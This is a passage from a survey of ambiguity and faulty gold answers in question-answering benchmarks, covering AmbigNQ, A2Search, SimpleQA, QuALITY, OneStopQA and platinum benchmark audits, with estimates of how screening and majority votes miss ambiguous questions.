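Twenty questions are too few to show how large the difference is. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%, so the true accuracy could be barely higher than 42%.

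The two percentages also come from different systems and were scored against different answers. The 13 correct responses agree with AmbigNQ's newly researched answers and came from a system that combined several models and had trained on AmbigNQ. The 42% measures matches with NQ-open's older answers, some of which are wrong, and came from a single model trained on NQ-open. Questions with only one answer may also be easier for other reasons.

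The paper's other results allow a check on the whole development set. The best system scored 42.3 F1 on all questions and 31.7 on those with several answers. If questions with several answers make up 51% of the set, the system's score x on single-answer questions must satisfy 0.49x + 0.51 × 31.7 = 42.3, so x is about 53, which is higher than 42 but well below 65.

The same calculation works for four systems trained only on NQ-open. On the development set, their F1 on single-answer questions is about 4 to 8 points higher than their exact-match score on NQ-open. On the test set, it ranges from about 3 points lower to 8 points higher. These systems could return several answers when Min and colleagues calculated F1, and the extra answers would have lowered their scores on single-answer questions.

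The inspected sample also contains 28 questions with several gold answers, and the system gave at least one valid answer to 21 of them. If any valid answer counts, it therefore did no worse on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. This supports the claim that a short list of gold answers causes correct answers to be marked wrong. But the sample again looks too favourable, because automatic marking accepted only 49.6% of the system's answers to such questions across the whole development set. Either the sample happened to favour the system, or the researchers accepted wordings that the marking program rejected.

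On the full development set, the system was right roughly half the time on both clear and ambiguous questions when scored against AmbigNQ's lists of valid answers. NQ-open probably understated performance, but by much less than the 23-point difference between 42% and 65%. Better gold answers and additional training account for part of that difference.

### An automatic count

Paying people to search Wikipedia is expensive. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, needed questions with several answers to train a language model that uses a search tool, and found them automatically in four steps:

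1. Sampling. Five search-capable models answer each question many times, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
2. Filtering. A judge model removes answers that mean the same as the gold answer, and a program removes exact duplicates. If a model never produces the gold answer, the pipeline discards all of that model's answers to the question, on the assumption that the question is too hard for it.
3. Verification. Four other models read the question, the record of the search and the proposed answer. Each labels the answer "supported", "partially supported" or "not supported". An answer survives if at least three of them choose "supported".
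4. Grouping. A language model merges answers that mean the same, such as "five" and "5".

With six attempts per model, this procedure found supported alternative answers for 12.7% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. With 16 attempts per model, it found them for 19.3% of 15,000 training questions. More attempts give the models more chances to find another answer, and also more chances to produce the gold answer and so pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues call their benchmark figures a coarse estimate.

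The share also rose for MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, from 19.7% to 27.6%. But for 2Wiki, a similar dataset, it fell from 8.6% with six attempts to 7.2% with 16, so the number of attempts can't explain every difference between the benchmark and training figures.

The filter probably makes the count of ambiguous questions too low. Across the training questions from all three datasets, it discarded a model's answers 27% of the time because none of them matched the gold answer. For 13% of the questions, no model matched the gold answer in any attempt, so the pipeline could not report an alternative even if one existed.

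Some of those questions are simply hard, but others may have a wrong or unusual gold answer. For example, if every model answered the question about the richest club with Leicester City, none would match the gold answer, Manchester City, and the pipeline would report no other valid answer.

The voting rule in the verification step also removes many valid answers. Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds on the 208,829 candidate answers left after filtering, and two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers for each:

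| Votes required | Candidates accepted | Valid according to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 56,986 | 64% |
| 2 of 4 | 36,096 | 79% |
| 3 of 4 | 19,529 | 96% |
| 4 of 4 | 9,655 | 99% |

If these percentages hold for all accepted candidates, a threshold of one vote keeps about 36,500 valid answers and a threshold of three keeps about 18,700. The chosen threshold of three gives clean training data but loses nearly half of the valid answers that at least one verifier recognised. A looser rule would not necessarily double the share of affected questions, because one question can have several candidates.

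### Why the estimates differ

A2Search-7B, the finished model from the same project, gave more than one answer to 23% of AmbigNQ's development questions, while the workers had found several answers for about 51% of the same questions. The gap between people and automatic methods therefore can't come only from different samples of questions. Most of the spread comes from what each study counts as another answer, what evidence it uses and how much confidence it requires before counting one.

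A stricter definition alone removes many of AmbigNQ's cases. Lee, Park and colleagues, who count only conflicting answers as ambiguity, rejected about a third of the "ambiguous" labels in their sample and changed few of the others. If the same rates held for the whole development set, the share of ambiguous questions would fall from 51% to about 34%:

| Estimate | What counts | Who searched | Share |
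| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigNQ, development set | Two or more plausible answers | Two workers | About 51% |
| The same set under Lee, Park and colleagues' test | Two or more conflicting answers | Two workers | About 34% (rough calculation) |
| A2Search, training questions | A supported answer outside the gold list | Five models, 16 attempts each | 19.3% |
| A2Search, benchmark questions | A supported answer outside the gold list | Five models, six attempts each | 12.7% |

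The 34% figure is only a guide, because Lee, Park and colleagues chose their sample to balance different kinds of question and first removed the questions whose answers change over time (321 of 2,000).

Much of the disagreement about definitions is about time. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", AmbigNQ lists separate questions for 2017, 2016 and June 2014. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that this isn't ambiguity, because "latest" has one answer and adding a year changes the question. They are right about the wording if we know when the question was asked. But if a benchmark keeps the same answer for years, correct responses will eventually differ from it.

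Tang and colleagues also reject cases where a rewritten question asks for something the original didn't. "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" counts as ambiguous in AmbigNQ partly because it could be rewritten to ask about the first woman. The original question doesn't mention women, so naming the first woman would be a wrong answer. In another case, the rewritten questions split "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" into its two parts, although a single response can answer both.

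However, AmbigNQ can list too many readings of a question as well as too few. Tang and colleagues selected 96 AmbigNQ questions that they considered truly ambiguous, then added missing readings to some of them and merged duplicates. For "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?", AmbigNQ had six rewritten questions but only two answers, Jim Steinman and Bonnie Tyler. Because they chose the 96 questions for their quality, their work shows what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are.

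A2Search also differs from AmbigNQ in that it looks only for answers outside the gold list. If the list for the US hockey question already contains both 1960 and 1980, neither counts as an alternative. AmbigNQ counts every question with two answers, whether or not NQ-open already accepts both. A2Search's approach is better suited to estimating how many correct responses a benchmark rejects, even though its procedure misses valid answers.

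It also counts answers that differ only in detail. In an example from 2Wiki, the question is where someone died. The gold answer is Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. This question is clear by Lee, Park and colleagues' test, but Çırağan Palace would still be wrong under exact match.

Studies that define ambiguity the same way can still reach different counts if they use different evidence. Tang and colleagues distinguish the valid answers to a question from those a particular model has learned. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and a model that has learned about only one film will find only one answer. In their experiments, larger models had generally learned more of the valid answers to AmbigNQ questions, but even the strongest had learned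 substantially fewer than the dataset lists. A search tool helps only if the model uses it to look for another reading. Huang and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, uses only the wording of a question.

The correct answer can also depend on the date of the evidence. "How many times csk reached final in ipl?" is about the Chennai Super Kings, an Indian cricket team. AmbigNQ's answer is eight, but the team played its eighth final in 2019, so a 2018 copy of Wikipedia would support seven.

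In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier datasets of ambiguous questions for not publishing the version of Wikipedia that annotators used, which makes it hard to tell a wrong answer from an outdated one. They limit the evidence for each of their own 200 questions to 20 retrieved passages and publish those passages, so other researchers can check every answer. However, an interpretation of a question doesn't count if none of its 20 passages mentions it.

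Finally, people differ in how unlikely a reading can be before they ignore it. Huang and colleagues report inconsistent thresholds in AmbigNQ but give no figure for them, though individual items support their observation. For "When did 'The Haves and the Have Nots' start?", the list of answers included the start of the television series, the start of the stage play and the dates of three episodes from 2017. For a question about when computers first used chips, the list gave only 1962, the year of a prototype, and left out 1974, when production machines used them. The worker on the chip question may have missed the evidence for 1974 instead of applying a stricter threshold.

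Lee, Park and colleagues removed an "ambiguous" label in nearly all of their corrections, which suggests that the errors don't cancel out in the total, as some would if thresholds were merely inconsistent. By their definition, AmbigNQ's workers were generally too quick to call a question ambiguous. Better instructions might narrow the differences between annotators' thresholds but probably wouldn't remove them, because the EfficientQA raters, who shared one set of instructions, agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time.

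## Screening questions before a benchmark is released

Natural Questions took its questions from a search log, so its builders could only sort them into good and bad. Builders who write their own questions can rule out second readings from the start, then ask other people to check them and discard those that fail. Both steps reduce ambiguity, but some always gets through, and strict checking may remove some of the hardest questions.

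### The rules quiz writers follow

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger recommend that benchmark builders copy the practices of quiz tournament organisers, who have dealt with disputed answers for decades. Their main example is Quizbowl, a team quiz for schools and universities. Its long questions start with obscure clues and end with well-known ones.

Quizbowl writers try to rule out wrong answers that a knowledgeable player could defend. One question begins "He's not Sherlock Holmes, but his address is 221B." The answer is Gregory House, the doctor in a television medical drama. Without the first few words, a player could make a good case for "Sherlock Holmes."

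Question writers also have to name the kind of answer early in the question and say how exact it must be. "Which organ does the right ventricle pump blood towards?" leaves much less room for disagreement than "where is blood pumped". A note such as "month and year required" tells readers how exact to be, and similar notes would have settled many of the disputes in Natural Questions.

Next to the answer, the writer lists which other responses to accept and which to reject. For a question about potential energy, the moderator accepts "gravitational potential energy", asks a player who says "energy" to be more specific, and rejects "potential", which is a different quantity in physics. A benchmark's gold list can include responses to accept and reject, but most benchmarks don't let a model try again with a more specific answer.

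A subject editor then removes remaining ambiguity and adjusts the accepted answers. For example, an expert would notice that *Hamlet*, *Antigone* and *Proof* all fit a question that asks only for a play in which someone's father has died. Writers also play-test the questions by answering them under the real scoring rules. In SearchQA, a dataset built from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, one gold answer is "Mark Twain". Most marking rules would reject his real name, Samuel Clemens, and a play-tester who lost the point for giving it would complain.

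Editors have limited time, so they start with the questions most likely to separate the best teams. They call these questions "the bubble". Boyd-Graber and Börschinger know of no benchmark builders who do the same. Builders could do so by running several current models before release and checking the questions that only some of the models answer correctly.

One objection is that quiz questions are artificial because the writer already knows the answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept this but reply that final exams are artificial too. The rules suit a benchmark meant to compare models fairly, but not one meant to show how models handle the vague questions people really ask.

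### SimpleQA's single-answer rule

OpenAI applied similar rules to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that models answer without a passage. Each question had to have a "single, indisputable answer" (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). The writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the law firm's name would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead, and to replace "when" with "what year" or "what date".

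Wei and colleagues also required that answers not change over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. They didn't let writers simply add "as of 2023", because they thought this would make the questions contrived.

Wei and colleagues used prompted versions of ChatGPT to check questions for missing units, answers that could change and multiple answers. Writers revised the questions that failed. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person judged that it had no such answer.

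Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the surviving questions to a third person to estimate how many were still faulty. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. After reading these by hand, they attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to mistakes by the third person. The other 28 came from faulty questions, so they estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. Ambiguity was among the most common faults. One type of question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another question asked when an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which happened in both 2014 and 2015.

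The 3% is probably too low. This test detects an ambiguous question only if the third person chooses a different reading from the first two. If two readings are equally popular, the test misses half of these questions, and it misses more if most people prefer the gold reading.

Ambiguous questions also remained in *ListQA* (2026), a newer benchmark whose questions have lists as answers, after a second annotator had checked every item. An audit of 481 questions found errors in 8, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%), most of them caused by ambiguous wording. The auditors compared each gold answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so they could easily have missed a second reading of a question if its answer was somewhere else.

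### Tying each option to the text

In a multiple-choice question, the wording can be clear and a "wrong" option can still be defensible. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, propose a way of writing options that makes this less likely. Each of the four options has a fixed relation to the passage. Their example asks about the purpose of a 1961 convention on drugs, in an article about coca leaves in Bolivia:

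| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (correct) | Follows from a marked stretch of text, the critical span | To regulate international drug policy |
| B | Misunderstands the critical span | To discuss whether Bolivians may chew coca |
| C | Uses information from another marked stretch, the distractor span | To discuss the status of Bolivia's constitution |
| D | Sounds plausible but has no support in the passage | To negotiate the extradition of traffickers |

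The writer therefore has to point to the words that make A correct, and each of the other options is wrong for a known reason. The guidelines also rule out questions that make the reader speculate, such as one about what someone probably thinks about an issue when the passage doesn't give that person's view.

Berzak and colleagues used the scheme to write OneStopQA, which has 486 questions about 162 paragraphs from the *Guardian*, each paragraph written at three levels of difficulty. A second annotator reviewed every question. In a pilot, 32 crowdworkers answered each one. The researchers re-examined a question if fewer than half of the crowdworkers chose the correct option, or if more than 30% chose the same wrong one.

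Three crowdworkers read each of 648 question-passage pairs from OneStopQA and 648 from RACE, a much larger dataset of almost 98,000 questions from school examinations. They decided whether one option was correct, or several, or none. For 18.3% of the RACE pairs, all three said there was no single correct answer, compared with 3.4% of the OneStopQA pairs. RACE's creators had estimated that 5.5% of its questions were invalid.

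The fixed structure is one plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. OneStopQA also had a review, a ban on speculation and a pilot, and it is small enough for a few people to revise every question several times. The pilot used the same crowdsourcing site as the comparison, so it had already exposed many of the questions that readers from that site find doubtful.

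Besides ambiguous questions, the 18.3% includes questions with no correct option and perhaps some that the readers found too hard. The figure is 22.5% in the high-school part of RACE and 8.0% in the middle-school part. On the other hand, requiring all three readers to agree is strict. If each reader independently notices a faulty question 70% of the time, all three notice it only 34% of the time.

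Berzak and colleagues used the same judgments to estimate score ceilings. They scored a valid question as 1 and an invalid one as the chance of guessing the keyed option among those the readers considered correct, or among all four if a reader found none correct. The ceiling is 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA. In the earlier score formula, RACE has a = 0.183, and m works out to about 0.39.

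Twelve students who answered questions from both datasets in a laboratory scored close to these ceilings, with 84.7% on RACE and 95.3% on OneStopQA. Most of their errors on RACE therefore probably came from bad questions rather than poor reading.

### Two writers and two kinds of validator in QuALITY

OneStopQA's writers worked on single paragraphs. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted multiple-choice questions about whole stories and articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens. They hired 22 freelance writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each passage, two of them wrote ten questions each, which were then screened.

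The pay scheme rewarded questions that were both hard and clear. A writer earned $12.50 per passage, and a bonus of $1.20 for each question that met three conditions:

- most validators who had read the passage agreed with the writer's answer
- most of them also rated the question as clear
- most validators who had only skimmed the passage got it wrong

A vague question might meet the last condition but would probably fail one of the others. On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus.

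In the skimming test, five people each read the question and its options, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and another 5 to answer. They didn't judge whether the question was clear. If most of them failed, the question went into a subset called QuALITY-HARD.

Other validators had unlimited time. They read the passage and answered all 20 questions. After each one, they also answered "Is the question answerable and unambiguous?" They had three choices:

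- "Yes, there is a single answer choice that is the most correct."
- "No, two or more answer choices are equally correct."
- No, because the question is unclear, or because the question or its options have nothing to do with the passage.

Each training question had three of these validators, and each development or test question had five. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half the votes went to one answer and most validators chose "yes". This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%). The 883 discarded questions aren't all ambiguous, because some lacked a majority answer, and Pang and colleagues don't report how many failed each test.

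Requiring a majority answer is a weak check on ambiguity, because three or four of the five validators may happen to choose the same option even when two are equally good. Detecting ambiguity therefore depends mostly on the question about clarity.

Individual validators agreed with the majority on whether a question was clear 92.6% of the time, but a validator who always chose "yes" would have agreed on at least 88.4% of all questions, because the majority had called every kept question clear. The pay also favoured "yes". Validators earned 50 cents per question only if both their answer and their verdict on clarity matched the majority, so anyone who noticed an ambiguity that others would probably miss had a better chance of being paid if they called the question clear.

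Pang and colleagues tested whether prospective validators could recognise ambiguity. Two of the ten questions in the entrance test were deliberately ambiguous, and candidates had to recognise at least one of them. 45 of the 148 candidates passed the whole test. The researchers had written or reviewed all ten questions themselves, but they later found that a third was accidentally ambiguous.

As a final check, three new people answered 367 of the kept questions and rated them clear 98.5% of the time. The original validators had rated the kept questions clear only about 94% of the time. Pang and colleagues had selected these questions partly for their good ratings, so one would expect new ratings to be slightly worse. The new raters may have been more lenient, or the 20 passages in the sample may have been unusually straightforward. Either way, the result doesn't establish that only 1.5% of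 QuALITY is ambiguous.

All this cost $9.10 per question, including the money spent on discarded questions, or about $61,000 for the whole dataset. Adding another validator is comparatively cheap, because the untimed validators earned an average of $14.63 for 20 questions, or 73 cents per question before fees.

### What a majority vote misses

More validators don't necessarily help, because a majority vote works only if most people notice the problem. Suppose that each of five validators has a probability p of noticing a particular ambiguity, and that they notice it independently. The chance that at least three notice it, so that the vote removes the question, is

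10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.4, the rule removes about 32% of ambiguous questions and leaves about two thirds in the benchmark. If p is 0.7, it removes about 84%. When fewer than half of validators notice an ambiguity, adding validators makes the vote less likely to remove the question. With only three validators, as for QuALITY's training questions, the rule removes 35% of ambiguous questions at p = 0.4.

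A lower threshold removes more ambiguous questions but also more clear ones. The last column of the table assumes that each validator wrongly objects to 5% of clear questions.

| Objections needed | Removed if p = 0.4 | Removed if p = 0.7 | Clear questions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 3 | 35% | 78% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 84% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 66% | 97% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | 92% | 99.8% | 23% |

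A threshold of two objections out of five looks like a good compromise under these assumptions. It removes twice as many of the less visible ambiguities as a majority vote, but it also removes about one clear question in 44.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some ambiguities are much easier to notice than others. If p is 0.7 for half of the ambiguous questions and 0.1 for the other half, the average is still 0.4, but the majority vote removes 42% of them instead of 32%. Nearly all of the removed questions come from the easily noticed half. Among the ambiguous questions that remain, about six in seven have a second reading that only one validator in ten would notice. More validators of the same kind would hardly help with those, but a subject editor or someone with a search engine might.

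*RECON* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in AI agents, still used majority votes to identify ambiguity. A question counted as ambiguous if at least two of three annotators flagged it. Seven questions in a sample of 200 met this threshold, and the builders reworded them before testing any model. They also investigated 22 questions that people had missed in the test of human performance. Three were ambiguous, and people had simply made mistakes on the other 19. Checking the questions that careful readers get wrong is therefore a useful second check, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the ambiguity.

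### Stricter filters for QuALITY

QuALITY's majority rule wasn't strict enough for several later studies of debate, which used its questions but needed each to have one clearly correct answer. In these studies, two people or models argue for different answers, and a judge who hasn't read the story chooses between them. If both answers are defensible, the judge's choice isn't evidence of whether debate works.

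Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used only questions from QuALITY-HARD that every untimed validator had answered correctly. Each debate was between the gold answer and the wrong option that validators had most often called the best distractor. Afterwards, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the gold answer was correct. They called it completely ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards "incorrect" another 3%. Assuming that judges have a 50% chance of getting each arguable question right, the paper estimates that their accuracy could reach at most about 92.5%.

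Even after unanimous validation, about one question in ten seemed arguable to a debater who had studied it in detail. Debaters examine questions much more closely than validators do, because one of them has to build the best possible case for the "wrong" option. Their ratings may also be biased, since arguing for an answer may make it seem more plausible to them. The highest accuracy judges could reach may be above 92.5%, because people can sometimes guess which answer the writer of an arguable question had in mind.

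*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a stricter selection, which kept a question only if every untimed validator chose the correct answer and rated the question as answerable and unambiguous. It also required that the writer's answer match the gold answer, that fewer than half of the timed validators answer correctly, and that the question need more than a sentence or two of context on average. For experiments with human judges, the researchers also read each question and its two remaining options.

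Far fewer of these questions seem to have been arguable. When the researchers pooled the verdicts of up to six human judges on each of 47 questions, weighted by confidence, the result matched the gold answer up to 98% of the time. At that rate, few of the questions could have had two equally defensible answers, although 47 is a small sample. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by other researchers, reports experiments on 400 questions selected in this way.

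*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes its QuALITY questions as "unambiguous", but the selection relied on the label HARD and on dropping questions with options such as "all of the above". The HARD label shows only that readers who skimmed the passage answered incorrectly, so it adds no evidence of clarity beyond the original majority vote.

### Does screening remove hard questions?

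A hard multiple-choice question needs tempting wrong options, but an option that is too tempting starts to look correct. When Harris and colleagues reviewed PubHealthBench, they found the boundary between a tempting wrong option and a arguably correct one subjective, so pairs of experts checked the first 150 questions and settled their disagreements as a group before single reviewers checked the other 650. If validators call a question ambiguous whenever they can't choose between two options, screening will also remove questions that are merely difficult.

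In QuALITY, individual validators rated hard questions as clear 92.8% of the time and easy ones 95.1% of the time, so they objected to hard questions about one and a half times as often (7.2% against 4.9%). Both figures cover only questions that passed the screen. If the discarded questions were mostly hard, the difference was larger before screening.

At least two explanations fit the ratings. Validators may have mistaken difficulty for ambiguity, in which case the screen probably removed some good hard questions. Or the hard questions may have been more ambiguous, because writers earned a bonus for questions that skimmers got wrong, and skimmers also get questions wrong when two options are good. In that case the screen worked as intended. Either way, the loss wasn't drastic, since 49.9% of the final dataset is still classed as hard.

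Selecting for difficulty also concentrates faulty questions. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, and models fail all of these but only 40% of the sound ones. If the builders keep only the questions that models fail, the share of faulty questions rises to 7%. SimpleQA's writers had to discard any question that all four test models answered correctly, which would have favoured ambiguous questions in the same way.

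*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Most of the cuts removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics or respected publishers' wishes about the use of their websites. In several of these steps, the researchers preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all got wrong. From the remaining 1,218 questions, they removed 145 because the question was ambiguous or reliable sources disagreed about the answer. That is 12%, four times the error rate OpenAI had estimated. The preference for difficult questions may explain part of the difference. The researchers also searched systematically for conflicting sources, whereas OpenAI had relied on one additional person's answer.

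The cleaned set was easier. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 56.5% after the 145 questions were removed, and to 58.4% after the gold answers to numerical questions were changed to ranges. The first rise implies that the model scored only about 36% on the removed questions, though corrections to other gold answers may account for some of the change. To restore the difficulty, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%.

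This order makes sense because removing easy questions from a clean set raises the share of faulty ones only slightly, while selecting the hardest questions first leaves many more faults to clean up. Models that can search the web score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so few of its remaining gold answers can be arbitrary, although such models also helped to check them. The test suite in *Thomson* (2026) still includes the benchmark as a set of questions with "single indisputable answers".

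Some newer benchmarks also combine the two kinds of screening. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) first selected questions that were hard for five open-weight models, then had three people verify each answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) excluded questions that at least one of three people could solve within 30 minutes of web searching. A separate team removed questions with more than one valid answer. Without that check, the time limit would have favoured questions for which searchers found a valid answer other than the writer's.

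OneStopQA shows that a test with clear questions can still be hard. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored higher on OneStopQA (86.0%) than on RACE (82.9%), but it was 12 points below OneStopQA's ceiling and only 6 points below RACE's. The cleaner dataset therefore had more room left to measure progress.

Builders who want to catch nearly all ambiguous questions have to accept discarding more clear ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test of an automatic filter on 800 questions that one of the researchers labelled by hand. The filter missed few of the ambiguous questions but also discarded some that a person considered clear. That loss is reasonable when a model can write new questions at almost no cost, but it is much harder to justify when each question costs $9.10 and the clear questions lost are likely to be the difficult ones.

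A question that draws an objection can also be reviewed instead of removed. For *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how well models handle long documents, two annotators independently checked each item and flagged any doubt. An expert then made the final decision and could have the question rewritten or the answer corrected. A single objection is enough to trigger a review, as in the last row of the table above, but a hard question can be kept if it is clear.

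## Finding and removing ambiguous questions in published benchmarks

Stricter checks before release can't help benchmarks already in use, so people have to search those for bad questions. Every question they remove makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. In the first audits, researchers read a small sample by hand. More recent audits use language models to choose which questions a person should read, or to judge ambiguity directly.

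### Two hand audits

CNN/Daily Mail, released in 2015, has more than a million training questions, all generated by a program from news articles on the two websites. Each article came with a few bullet points summarising it. The program removed a name from a bullet point, and the model had to work out from the article which name was missing. To prevent models from answering from general knowledge, the program also replaced the names in the article with numbered markers. To assign the markers, it had to guess which phrases referred to the same person or thing.

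Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, analysed a small sample of the questions by hand and built their own systems. The best system answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail questions correctly, and combining five copies added a few points. The researchers concluded that there was little prospect of answering the last 20% correctly, because most of those questions had faults introduced when the dataset was prepared automatically.

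Sometimes the program failed to link two phrases that referred to the same thing. In an article about a *Star Wars* novel, it didn't connect "the character" with the character's name. If the program gives one person two markers, a reader can identify the right person and still choose the wrong marker. In other items, hiding the names removed so much information that even a person couldn't determine the answer. Such a question is underspecified, although the original bullet point was clear to readers of the website.

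Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, compared six datasets by the same criteria. They drew 50 items at random from each development set and labelled, among other features, whether the gold answer was sound. They called an answer "debatable" if the passage supported several plausible answers, if the gold answers contradicted each other, or if the passage contained a more specific answer. They called it "wrong" if it was factually incorrect and the passage contained the correct answer.

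The shares of debatable answers in four of the datasets were high:

| Dataset | Debatable | Problems among the debatable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MS MARCO | 34% | In 53%, the gold answer is an arbitrary choice from several |
| NewsQA | 32% | In 44%, the passage has a more precise answer |
| MultiRC | 28% | In 29%, the passage has a more precise answer; in another 29%, it is unclear whether correct options have to be right separately or together |
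| HotpotQA | 16% | In 25%, the gold answer is an arbitrary choice from several |

For one NewsQA-style question, "what did jolie say?", the gold answer is that she feels passionate about Haiti, but in the passage she also says that Haitians are dignified and calm. For another, which asks where a storm killed someone, the gold answer is Arkansas, but the passage also gives the county.

Both examples have only one reasonable reading. As with the question about the Colosseum, the list of gold answers is too short. The 34% for MS MARCO is therefore an estimate of how often exact match could reject a good answer, which is a broader problem than ambiguity. HotpotQA has its own cause. Its questions require two Wikipedia passages, and its builders added distractor passages after collecting the answers. An added passage sometimes happens to answer the question better than the original.

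It can also be unclear whether an answer is "debatable" or "wrong". One passage reports that an aircraft engine has cost taxpayers $1.2 billion since 2004 and will need at least $2.9 billion more. The question asks for the cost of the project, and the dataset's answer is $2.9 billion. Schlegel and colleagues label this answer wrong because the total is $4.1 billion. They are probably right, but a reader who wanted to know what finishing the engine would cost might accept $2.9 billion.

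With 50 items per dataset, the shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 48% for MS MARCO and 8% to 29% for HotpotQA, so even the largest difference in the table is uncertain. One researcher labelled every item, and a second labelled a fifth of them. Their agreement averaged 0.82 F1 across all the features they labelled, including grammar and types of reasoning, so this figure doesn't show how well they agreed on which answers were debatable.

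### The platinum procedure

Reading questions at random wastes effort if most of them are sound. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, instead used models' mistakes to choose which questions to read. They wanted to know whether leading models had really mastered older benchmarks on which they scored 90% or 95%. Researchers often don't find out, because they blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark.

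Their answer is what they call a platinum benchmark, one that people have cleaned so carefully that a score of 100% is possible. They made platinum versions of 15 benchmarks, three of which test reading comprehension: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. For each of these three, the procedure was:

1. Draw 250 items at random.
2. Have several leading models answer them.
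3. Read every item that at least one model gets wrong.
4. Keep the item as it is, correct its gold answer, add further accepted answers, or remove it.

The method assumes that good models' answers should differ from the gold answer if it is wrong, and from each other if the question is badly written.

In a typical correction, the researchers changed the gold answer from 12 to 11 for a DROP question about how many days passed between the end of a battle on 29 September and executions on 10 October.

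Additions were much more common than corrections. The researchers added any valid answer that a model had given, plus other valid answers they could think of. For example, they added "Salma Hayek" to the gold answer "Salma Hayek Pinault" for the HotpotQA question "which Mexican and American film actress is Ethel Houbiers French voice of?"

They removed questions whose wording was contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise defective, because such questions are often hard to fix. They also removed questions with too many possible answers to list, such as "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?" One question removed from SQuAD 2.0 was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker who needed an unanswerable question had changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing one.

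### How many items they removed

Of the 250 items from each benchmark, the paper reports removing 66 from HotpotQA (26%), 86 from SQuAD 2.0 (34%) and 41 from DROP (16%). Its text mentions problems with "up to 30%" of the examples, which is too low for SQuAD 2.0. Counting the four SQuAD 2.0 items with a corrected answer raises that benchmark's share to 36%.

The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, gives a fuller breakdown:

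| What happened to the item | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every model matched the gold answer, so nobody read it | 48 | 78 | 30 |
| Someone read it and kept the gold answer | 46 | 43 | 2 |
| Someone read it and changed the gold list | 89 | 43 | 177 |
| Someone read it and removed it | 67 | 86 | 41 |

The number of questions removed from HotpotQA is one higher here than in the paper. An update to HotpotQA and DROP on 26 February 2025, listed in the file history of *platinum-bench* on Hugging Face, may explain the difference.

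Few of the changes to the gold lists corrected wrong answers. Vendrow and colleagues corrected only six in HotpotQA, four in SQuAD 2.0 and six in DROP. Most of the 177 changes to DROP concern only the form of the answer. For a question about the number of scoring drives in one half of a football match, for example, the new list accepts "1", "one" and "1 scoring drive".

The procedure therefore saved less reading than one might expect. People still had to look at 172 of the 250 SQuAD 2.0 items, 202 of the HotpotQA items and 220 of the DROP items. A judge model that recognised rewordings could have spared them many of these items.

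The removals don't show how common ambiguity is either. The question about Bahrain has no reasonable reading, so it isn't ambiguous. The question about the Edict is clear but open-ended, and Vendrow and colleagues attribute most of the problems in the reading-comprehension sets to such questions. They had to remove these because their marking program compares responses with a list of answers. They could have kept some if they had used a judge model that read the passage. The 34% for SQuAD 2.0 is therefore the share of items that people considered unsuitable for automatic matching. It is not surprising that this is much higher than the 18% of RACE items that crowdworkers unanimously rejected.

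### Ambiguity that no model exposes

An ambiguous question passes this procedure if every model happens to choose the gold interpretation, because then nobody reviews it. Vendrow and colleagues point this out and describe their counts of faulty items as a lower bound.

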